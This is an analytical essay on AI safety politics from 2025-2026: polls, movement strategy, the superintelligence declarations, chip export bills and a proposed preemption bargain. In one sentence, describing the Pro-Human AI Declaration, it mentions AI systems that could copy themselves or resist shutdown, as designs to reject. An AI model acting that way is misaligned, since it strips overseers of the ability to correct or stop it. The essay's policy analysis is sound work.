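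Polls confirm that many people dislike AI. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one, and only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse balance in the poll (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how advances in AI would affect the number of job opportunities. Seventy per cent expected fewer, up from 56% in April 2025, while 7% expected more and 18% expected little difference.

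Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) drew on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. According to Transformer, existential risk came last among their concerns about AI in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that extinction worries people less because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. The paper concludes that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation and that concrete harms are more likely to do so. Two of its authors work for Seismic, which exists to engage the public on AI, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

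By November 2026, dislike of AI had apparently begun to affect many votes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Voters are not always good judges of their own motives, but a politician would be rash to ignore a number that large. However, a politician can't infer from it whether to regulate biological risks or the local electricity supply.

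### Leicht's objections and the replies

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against this strategy in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 essay. He thinks that useful policy requests change too fast for a mass movement. People join a movement because of a specific demand, and leaders who drop it look like traitors. But the right demand for frontier AI depends on technical facts that keep changing, such as how much computing power goes into training a model versus running it. He argues that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability, or around a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would by 2025 have been fighting for something unworkable.

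He adds that AI safety advocates have no visible measure of success. Road-safety campaigners could shift their demands from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so AI safety leaders would struggle to explain such a change to their followers.

Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI, welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. This way of holding a varied membership together is close to what Stix and Maas recommend, but it does not address Leicht's complaint that movements get stuck with their solutions.

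A better answer is that some demands go out of date slowly. Whistleblower protection and public expertise do not depend on a computing threshold, and Stix and Maas list greater durability as one benefit of choosing shared policies. Leicht accepts that such measures are useful but says they are too small to rally anyone. He is probably right, but unions and churches already have members who turn up for other reasons, and their leaders can add these measures to the list they take to legislators.

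Leicht also expects other causes to capture the movement. Most people who support AI regulation do so because they worry about jobs, inequality or the environment, or because they distrust technology companies. These concerns are easier to campaign on than loss of control, and their supporters would soon outnumber the people who founded the movement. Politicians could then satisfy the demand for AI regulation with measures that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

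Transformer replies that a cause that already comes last in the polls may need a coalition to be considered at all. That low ranking holds for public opinion but not for legislation. Few voters put catastrophic risk first, but SB 1047 and SB 53 dealt mainly with it because experts and small advocacy groups had got it into the text. Safety advocates could therefore lose this influence if larger partners take over the drafting.

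Leicht also worries that sponsored popular campaigns look artificial. He believes the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because senators thought the public opposition was genuine. If safety funders had visibly built that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls against it. He writes that Trump administration officials were already watching where safety groups got their money and readily dismissed advice they could trace to the field's main funders.

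People who want a movement reply that votes count no matter who prompted them. Leicht answers that a few thousand organised votes matter to politicians mainly as a sign of wider public opinion, and that they stop being a sign of it once somebody has paid to organise them. His example is less clear than he suggests, because safety groups had helped organise the opposition to the ban and the ban still failed. The 2026 exit poll further weakens his objection, since no foundation could create the opinions of half the electorate. Opponents can still claim that a particular demand, such as a limit on frontier training, comes from donors rather than voters.

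He also fears that hardliners' conduct will discredit the experts. Some evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the man arrested for it had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack.

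Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, points out that radicals can also help moderates. Insulate Britain was unpopular for blocking major roads, but based on its research, her organisation credits the protests with drawing attention to home insulation, after which moderate groups won changes in policy. Leicht, who knows of similar research, replies that radicals help only if the public can tell them apart from moderates, which is difficult when both have the same funders. Another argument for organising, made by Transformer, is that it gives angry people something lawful to do.

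Leicht supports some alliances over present-day harms. He would like more groups that each speak for one constituency, and his model is Encode, which used its standing as a youth organisation to work on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Other groups might represent workers, or artists worried about copyright. He and McCoy therefore disagree less than the title of Leicht's essay suggests. Both would work with unions, but Leicht would keep the partners separate so that none of them can change the others' demands or damage their reputations.

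### Allies who share only a word

Some safety advocates object to what they call "conflationary alliances", whose members use one term for different aims. "AI safety" can mean preventing human extinction, keeping teenagers away from manipulative chatbots or stopping a company from leaking personal data. The members have not agreed on what a law should require, and they don't realize this because they use the same term. A legislator can then choose the meaning that is easiest to satisfy and claim to have delivered safety. This differs from an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the partners agree on what the law should require but disagree about why.

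A related objection is that an alliance over present-day harms may not build support for drastic measures. Some safety advocates think that only something like an international halt to frontier development would help much. Few voters would accept a halt unless they believed in the danger, and someone who joined the alliance over a data centre's water use has been given no reason to believe in it. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works at an AI evaluation company, told Transformer that the two sides also have trouble agreeing on the facts about water use.

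But people can learn before or after they join. Sherman knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in TIME. Akshyae Singh, who trains online video creators to explain AI safety, says his parents can follow the argument when someone puts it plainly. An alliance over present-day harms would at least give safety advocates an audience. They could use it to explain the danger, or avoid the subject to keep their partners happy.

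### Two broad declarations

The Future of Life Institute has twice tried to get a very broad alliance to endorse limits on the most advanced AI. It published the first text, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

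The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed. The count on the official site later reached 71,390, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

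*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects their comments, which show how differently they understood the sentence. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, Bengio might want to go ahead, while Moore would probably still object.

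Until then they can support the same prohibition, so their agreement goes beyond wording. But the sentence does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus, what counts as public support or how a government would detect a forbidden project. Zvi Mowshowitz defends the omission in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks the statement was meant to make it widely known how many people object, which does not require a particular policy.

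The institute published a poll with the statement. Only 5% of Americans supported the existing, largely unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, and the 64% is the better figure, because a person can want more regulation without wanting to wait for a scientific consensus.

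The second text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is much longer and contains 33 principles. The coalition drafted them at several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans before publishing them on 4 March. Its organisational signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Safety groups such as Encode, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Alliance for Secure AI also signed.

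This broader text still addresses catastrophic risk. Its opening principles repeat the prohibition on superintelligence, call for off-switches in powerful systems, and reject designs that would let an AI system copy itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Later principles address present-day harms in similar detail. They call for tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm or target children in prohibited ways.

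This is weak evidence against Leicht's prediction, because nobody had to give anything up to include another principle, whereas a bill's sponsors have to decide which clauses are worth losing votes over. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, already attached a note saying that the liability provisions would need further work before they became policy.

The list of signatories also shows a drawback of such an alliance, since neither R Street nor TechFreedom, which campaigned against SB 1047, is on it. The institute's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project". Dean Ball had warned that a popular front would turn against technology in general. The declaration does not go that far, since it praises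 AI tools that improve health and prosperity, but few techno-optimists would want to join a movement that describes their industry as Toscano does.

For this declaration the institute polled 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, showing them pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Sixty-nine per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. A sponsor that writes both statements can make its own side sound more reasonable, so these majorities are probably too large. Still, the two measures had nearly equal support, even though Seismic found that extinction comes last among people's worries. Many people will support a precaution if offered it, even if they would not have asked for it.

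The actions that followed mostly addressed present-day harms. Five days after the declaration, Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The institute was also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. By December 2026 the United States had not prohibited superintelligence. In May the populists had asked for government vetting, which was more promising for safety advocates, though no evidence shows that the declaration caused the request.

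### Export controls on AI chips

Chip exports are a harder test because the allies have had to agree on the text of bills. Frontier developers need very large numbers of advanced chips, and the leading supplier, Nvidia, is American. US export restrictions can therefore make it harder for Chinese companies to train the most capable models.

Security hawks want controls on chip exports to China because they fear that its armed forces will use the chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized", and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of endangering it for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some pro-growth think tanks, such as the Institute for Progress,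 support controls to preserve America's lead in computing power. Safety advocates can support them because having fewer well-equipped competitors might reduce the pressure to cut corners. Devices that track where chips are could also help inspectors verify a future international limit on AI.

These partners lost a fight over chip exports in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, by the Republican senator Jim Banks and Warren, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October, but Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports that negotiators left both this act and federal preemption of state AI laws out of the final text. Safety advocates had supported the act and opposed preemption.

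The next attempt split the right. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review certain chip sales as it does major arms sales. David Sacks and the activist Laura Loomer attacked the bill for limiting Trump's authority, and Mast accused its critics of repeating Nvidia's talking points (Newsmax, *GOP Rift*, 2026). The committee still approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). That version would require officials to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences and let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution.

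A scandal then gave the bill's supporters a new chance to press for it. Lau and colleagues report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought many of Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. In November Huang acknowledged an affair with her. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Megaspeed had already been accused of helping to send restricted chips to China. Republican and Democratic sponsors of three chip bills cited the affair or shared news of it as they pressed Congress to include the bills in the annual defence authorisation.

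By 4 December, House and Senate leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to do so, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The three bills cover different parts of the supply chain:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described the November draft as a permanent ban. The act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
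- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would extend controls on chipmaking machines to foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, after a period of negotiation with allied governments. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies could still do this with American permission.

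Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected Trump to win some concessions in return.

Opponents argue that export controls will help Chinese chipmakers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent is a fair warning, though Beijing might have promoted Huawei's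 chips even if American ones had been freely available. The MATCH Act would address part of his concern by making the machines that produce such chips harder to obtain.

He also quotes an industry association's view that chip tracking is untested and may not be feasible. That view became harder to defend when Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install Nvidia software that can report the location of Nvidia processors.

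Unlike the two declarations, the alliance on chips has specific rules that its members can support for different reasons. Safety groups were on the winning side, but that side seems to have won mainly because of the security argument and the scandal. The bills also wouldn't make American frontier developers more careful, and the GAIN AI Act might even have sped them up by giving them priority access to scarce chips. Hawks want the United States to win the race with China, while Kokotajlo's group wants the two countries to regulate AI together. If China offered to limit its frontier models in exchange for American chips and matching limits on American companies, some safety advocates would want to accept, but most of their present allies on export controls would probably refuse.

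## The bargain proposed in October 2025: federal safety rules in exchange for preemption

In 2024 Dean Ball warned safety advocates not to join a popular front with the left. In October 2025, after leaving the Trump White House, he offered them an alternative, a draft federal law that would create national disclosure rules for AI developers and, in return, stop states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. A week later Anton Leicht, the critic of mass movements, took up the idea and argued for a wider settlement between safety advocates and the tech right.

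### Ball's draft bill

Ball called his draft the Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act and explained it in Hyperdimensional. It has four main parts.

The proposal would leave existing liability law in place. Under the common law, the rules judges have built up through past cases, someone injured by a carelessly designed product can sue its maker. A federal statute, Section 230, protects internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. Ball argues that AI companies have no such protection, so legislators do not need new laws to hold them responsible for harm. He had changed his position, since his 2024 model bill and his plan for private auditing had both limited developers' liability. He still thinks liability law may need major changes in the long run.

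The bill would require large frontier developers to disclose how they test their models for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks. It identifies these developers by their annual spending on AI research and development. Ball based this part of the bill on California's SB 53, which also lets companies decide which precautions to take.

Developers whose language models have many monthly users would separately have to publish their model specifications, including any political or cultural bias they had deliberately built in. An annex would explain how they identify children and what they change for them. Ball set different thresholds for the two requirements because some companies should face only one. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to need a published specification but spends too little on research to need a frontier safety disclosure.

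Ball took the specification rule partly from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and partly from an executive order against "woke AI" that he had helped write in the White House. The rule could appeal to conservatives who want to check for political bias, parents who want to read the annex, and safety advocates who want to compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended. But the bill would not require any particular behaviour, so a company could comply by admitting that it did nothing special for children.

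In exchange, for three years states could not enact AI-specific laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure requirements or mental health. The ban would protect only developers. A state could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI, decide which systems its own agencies buy, and apply its general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The ban would then lapse automatically, while the federal disclosure duties would remain.

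As Ball describes it, the bar would not cover every state law on frontier AI. It would stop a state from writing its own disclosure rules, but a law like SB 1047, which required developers to take reasonable care, does not clearly belong to any of the four areas.

### What each camp would gain and lose

Safety advocates would gain a permanent federal version of SB 53 that also covered companies with large research budgets and little revenue. However, they already had much of the benefit, because anyone in any state can read a safety framework published under California law. They would also lose the chance, for three years, to win stricter disclosure laws in other states. New York's RAISE Act was still waiting for the governor's signature in October 2025, so the bill might have blocked at least its disclosure rules.

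The bargain would spare accelerationists from state laws modeled on Colorado's AI Act. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, describe the act as the only comprehensive state law with significant requirements for AI developers. It covers systems that help make important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs and health care. Developers must document these systems and assess them for bias, and they face liability if they fail to take reasonable care against discrimination. In return for three years' protection from such laws, accelerationists would have to accept a permanent federal duty, which Ball considered a small concession.

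Groups outside the bargain would lose the most. Civil-rights organisations would lose new state laws on biased algorithms, and child-safety groups would lose state laws on chatbots and mental health. The children's annex would give parents information but let companies decide which protections to provide.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI declined to say whether the trade was worth making, but he wrote in *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) that Ball had struck roughly the right balance between the dangers of state overregulation and premature preemption. He thought the "mental health" category was much too broad. Ball probably meant AI systems that provide therapy, but his definition would also have blocked harmless or useful laws on local matters. Bullock added that even three years of preemption might be too long, since ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier, and suggested two.

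Bullock also argued that preemption should be about as broad as the federal policy that accompanies it. By that standard, Ball's exchange is fair for disclosure, where a federal rule would replace the state ones, but in the other areas it mostly removes the states' power and puts nothing comparable in its place. Bullock accepts that Congress can sometimes do this. In 1978 Congress stopped the states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while reducing federal regulation of them. But governments had been regulating air travel for decades, and Congress had specifically decided that competition would work better, whereas it had made no such decision about discriminatory algorithms.

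Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress is most likely to act when supporters of regulation can compromise with an industry that fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. For example, carmakers opposed California's emissions limits in the 1960s, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits.

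The federal rule may be weak, however. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a far weaker national standard.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins saw little sign of conflicting state rules for AI developers. States had passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024, but most were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children. The lack of conflict gave safety advocates a reason to wait, because the industry might make a better offer once more states had acted.

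### Leicht's case for an early deal

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argued that waiting would hurt both camps. His reason was that voters were starting to notice AI, mostly its effects on jobs and children, and to let it affect their votes.

He accepted that this would help safety advocates against accelerationists, since an electorate that dislikes AI tends to favour regulation. But he expected larger groups with other concerns to dominate AI politics, as he had argued in his essay against a safety movement, so safety advocates would have an advantage in a debate that mattered less. He did not expect their new partners to protect them, because coalitions tend to drop junior members' provisions when a bill needs votes.

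Leicht thought accelerationists had their own reasons to hurry, because they were as powerful as they would be for some time and the coalition against deregulation was growing.

Leicht's deadline for the bargain was the congressional elections of November 2026. The next Congress would not meet until January 2027, and several generations of AI models might appear before then. Campaigns would also have tested anti-AI messages by that time, and politicians would be planning for the 2028 presidential election. Some safety advocates hoped for a Democratic victory, but Leicht pointed out that a bill backed by only one party would still probably fail in the Senate.

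He also wanted to prevent an expensive fight between the camps. Leading the Future, the accelerationists' super PAC, had announced an initial $100 million and reportedly planned to copy Fairshake, a super PAC that had scared many politicians out of opposing the cryptocurrency industry. Leicht imagined its staff calling congressional offices to remind them of Fairshake and read out a list of groups to avoid. Many offices would comply, because few voters would punish a politician for ignoring frontier safety. The same threat would work less well against child-safety groups, who might find it easier to get meetings if they broke with safety advocates.

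Safety donors could fund their own super PAC, but it could not protect everyone, and many legislators would rather have no AI money in their races at all. In a second essay, Leicht told the tech right that it would waste money too, because its most serious opponents were inside the Republican Party. Supporting Democrats against them would cause trouble with the tech right's allies, and attacking them in primaries might help candidates who liked to present themselves as targets of big technology companies.

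Leicht also argued in that essay that populists would be worse partners than the tech right. The tech right had gained influence by providing expertise and business connections, not large numbers of voters, so it did best on issues the public ignored. If AI became a major election issue, Leicht expected populists to replace the tech right. He thought they understood the technology less well and would probably restrict AI exports, slow its adoption at work and push dangerous development into secrecy.

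He acknowledged that people who think slower deployment makes AI safer should prefer the populists. He knew that Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed a bill with frontier safety provisions, but he gave this little weight because legislators can propose strong measures without having to govern by them.

The tech right's commitments deserved similar caution. Leicht's main evidence that it cared about safety was the White House's AI Action Plan, and he conceded that plans were not yet policy. His low opinion of populists looks less justified since they asked for government vetting in May 2026.

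His most practical point was that the tech right kept Republicans divided. The White House favoured the industry while many Republicans in Congress sympathised with the populists, so outsiders could sometimes use one faction to delay the other. If populists also controlled AI policy in the White House, safety advocates would lose that option.

### More safety rules, and private talks

Leicht did not think safety advocates should accept Ball's bill as written. Its main offer on safety was to turn SB 53 into federal law, and Congress seemed unlikely at the time to displace SB 53 anyway. He doubted that safety advocates would risk their alliances for something they could probably keep without a deal. He thought a deal would need at least something like light-touch testing before a model's release or basic regulation of the largest developers as companies.

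In return, safety advocates would have to keep their demands narrow, without adding clauses on jobs or discrimination to please their partners, and accept preemption of state laws beyond frontier safety. Accelerationists had little reason to sign a deal that replaced many state AI laws with equally broad federal ones.

Leicht wanted the early talks to be private. If safety groups openly offered to trade away state laws and the deal then failed, their allies would remember the offer. Showing interest could also weaken the groups' bargaining position. Some safety advocates had already taken Ball's proposal as a sign that accelerationists could not pass preemption alone, and accelerationists might draw a similar conclusion about the safety groups.

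He therefore suggested starting with organisations that had fewer commitments to the coalition and with researchers who could publish a counterproposal. Larger groups would join only when a deal looked likely, and even then they would not have to endorse it. They could express mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight it.

This would help negotiators explore terms without committing anyone, but it depends on keeping partners uninformed about a bargain that would preempt their own laws. It also could not have been very secret, since Leicht described the whole plan in a public newsletter.

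### The reception at The Curve

People from both camps had already discussed such a bargain at The Curve, a three-day conference in Berkeley in early October. The public attendee list, quoted in *Reflections on The Curve 2025*, included Ball, Kokotajlo, Bengio, Brad Carson and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

Leicht reported in *A Coalition For The Future* that preemption dominated many of the private conversations there. Nearly everyone he met would have enacted the "grand bargain" if they could. But many of them had been on opposite sides of SB 1047, and they doubted that the other camp would keep its word. Some wondered whether they could get better terms by outmanoeuvring the other camp.

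Leicht wanted the deal, which may have affected whom he talked to and what he remembered. Other accounts support only his description of a cooperative mood. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Bending the Curve*, wrote that accelerationists and people worried about AI mostly got along. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, observed in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* that both camps often started from the same facts and valued transparency. One camp hoped transparency would reveal early signs of danger, while the other hoped it would build public trust. Ball and Kokotajlo had reached much the same agreement a year earlier. No participant in the *Reflections* collection discussed trading transparency for preemption.

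Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, left the conference thinking about a different alliance. He told Second Thoughts that Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right had similar fears about AI and might be able to form a coalition. Joe Allen, an editor at Bannon's *War Room*, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, also attended. Both came from movements that might lose their state laws in a bargain.

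### The quarrel over Anthropic

Clark closed the conference with a talk he later published as an essay. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid". He made a mild policy request, asking people in the industry to tell the public what worried them, listen to the response and work out a policy from there.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Clark answered that Anthropic preferred a federal standard and had supported SB 53 because it was light and would produce evidence for federal rules. He also recommended a threshold to protect startups. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2* reproduces the exchange.

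Anthropic's record does not support the claim about the states. The company had pushed for a weaker SB 1047, and it endorsed SB 53, which exempts most startups from the heaviest requirements. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework. The attack came even though Anthropic and Sacks apparently agreed on roughly the rule that Ball wanted Congress to adopt.

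Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss completely. Based on long experience with corporate claims, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere. But a company can sincerely fear its technology and still gain from rules that its smaller rivals find harder to follow. Whether it gains depends on the law's threshold, which Clark had offered to discuss.

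Amodei responded a week after the attack with a statement praising Vice President JD Vance's view of AI, in an attempt to separate Sacks from the rest of the administration.

Sriram Krishnan, the other White House adviser on AI, set out the tech right's complaints more fully. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Krishnan accused safety groups of allying with the left, resenting their loss of influence, and trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Ball's bill tried to address a complaint similar to the last of these.

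Krishnan also had complaints that legislation could not resolve. He thought safety organisations employed capable people but lacked humility about their biases. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why so many forecasters of rapid AI progress depended on funders such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. He urged the groups to spend more time with people who use AI in ordinary work, and with sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

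Mowshowitz agreed that more varied views would improve forecasting and advocacy, though he considered 10% an exceptionally low estimate of the danger. He replied to the point about money that hardly anyone else wanted to fund such forecasts. Krishnan's question about bias was reasonable, but an organisation devoted to preventing a disaster will attract people who think it likely. A better test of its technical work is whether outsiders can check the results.

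Leicht read Krishnan's post as an opening because Krishnan had told safety advocates what they would have to change. He thought Sacks attacked safety advocates because the Republican Party had no AI safety senators, which made the advocates a safer target than Republicans who worried about jobs or children. That explanation is discouraging for a deal, since Sacks would still have had the same incentive after safety advocates made concessions.

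He escalated the dispute in November. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires associated with effective altruism.

### Distrust, betrayal and better terms later

Mowshowitz thought most safety advocates would accept a genuine compromise if most accelerationists would do the same. He said safety advocates already supported faster construction of power plants and wider use of AI, and received only abuse in return. He argued that rewarding opponents who were still attacking would encourage more attacks. Ball could offer little reassurance, since he had left the administration and could not commit it to his bill.

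Safety groups also had obligations to the partners who had helped them defeat the moratorium in July. Leicht admitted that negotiating openly would damage these relationships, but he thought loyalty alone did not win legislation. But loyalty had just helped preserve the states' power to legislate. If a safety group gave up its partners' laws, it could not count on their help the next time Congress threatened laws the group supported.

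Some safety advocates also expected better terms later. They could hope for a friendlier Congress, or for more state laws that would make the industry eager to settle. Leicht replied that these changes would weaken accelerationists without giving safety advocates a way to pass their own measures.

If accelerationists were losing power, they should have been willing to offer more as time passed, and safety advocates could have waited for a better offer. Leicht's argument therefore holds only if accelerationists would lose the ability to deliver a deal before they became willing to improve their offer.

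### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers helps show where the disagreement lies. Let V be the value of the federal law to safety advocates, L the value of the state laws they would lose, and W the gain they expect from waiting. Let p be the chance that the deal passes if they seek it, and C the damage to their existing alliances.

If they do not seek a deal, they expect W. If they do, they receive V − L when it passes and still have W when it fails, but they pay C in both cases. Their expected result is p(V − L) + (1 − p)W − C. This is better than W only if:

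p(V − L − W) > C

Suppose that V = 10, L = 3, W = 4 and p = 0.3. The left side is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, so seeking the deal is worthwhile only if the damage to alliances is less than 0.9. If W rises to 7, the left side becomes zero, and seeking the deal is not worthwhile even if it is certain to pass, because any damage to alliances is a net loss.

The dispute was mainly about W and C. Both sides could see roughly what Ball's bill offered, and Leicht agreed with the sceptics that it offered too little on safety. Leicht set W low because he expected safety advocates to be pushed aside as AI became a more salient political issue. Someone who expected frightening evidence about AI or a more sympathetic Congress would set W much higher. Leicht also thought the existing alliances would produce few laws on frontier safety, so he set C low. Anyone who expected to need those allies against another moratorium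 would set C higher.

His advice on secrecy was a way to reduce C. If allies learned about the talks only when a deal was about to pass, safety advocates would suffer C only if the talks got that far. The condition would become V − L − W > C, and with the first set of numbers they could tolerate damage of up to 3. But a leak would cause the damage sooner, and the damage would probably be greater because the allies would feel deceived.

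Asking for more safety content, such as mandatory testing, could raise V but reduce p. If V rose to 12 and p fell to 0.2, the limit on C would be 0.2 × 5, or 1.0. That is only slightly higher than 0.9, even though the law would be considerably better.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Congress soon returned to preemption without adopting Ball's bargain. On 20 November, Republicans began a last-minute attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Bullock noted at the time that they had not published a text. He expected the attempt to fail because it needed votes from at least seven Democratic senators, who would want a substantial federal policy in return.

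By then, a draft executive order had leaked that told federal agencies to obstruct state AI laws through several legally doubtful methods. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht interpreted the draft as a way to pressure Congress. Many legislators were content to leave AI to the states, but the prospect of a messy legal fight might persuade them to pass a federal framework instead. Without public legislative text, however, the White House had nothing specific to push them towards.

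The expensive fight that Leicht had hoped to prevent was also beginning. Leading the Future started a three-week campaign for preemption and now called for a federal framework, but it had not proposed any wording. It chose Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, as its first electoral target. Leicht found the choice puzzling because people generally considered Bores and his bill moderate, and he thought it made accelerationists' talk of compromise harder to believe. News of a rival super PAC for AI safety emerged at about the same time.

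The opposition again ranged from Bannon to Gordon-Levitt, who had been at The Curve less than two months earlier. Most large AI companies avoided a public position. This exposed OpenAI to suspicion that it supported the campaign, because its president, Greg Brockman, had helped found Leading the Future.

Mondaq reported that negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill in December. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that each law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute. The order imposed no safety duties on frontier developers, but it did ask officials to draft a preemption law for Congress, with an exception for state laws on child safety.

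The two camps kept talking. Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve* lists Krishnan, by then a former White House adviser, among the speakers for October 2026. After the White House began blocking some frontier model releases, Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argued that Congress had "more room than ever" for a deal.

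## Child-safety and deepfake bills that leave out catastrophic risk

Ball and Leicht had proposed that Congress exchange preemption of state AI laws for safety rules on frontier AI. In 2026 the White House instead sought to exchange limits on state AI laws for new rules on children's safety and deepfakes. Neither its March legislative framework nor, according to journalists, the package it discussed with Senator Marsha Blackburn in June gave companies any new duty to prevent a catastrophe. Some safety advocates had hoped to attach such duties to popular bills like these.

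### How a clause drops out of a bill

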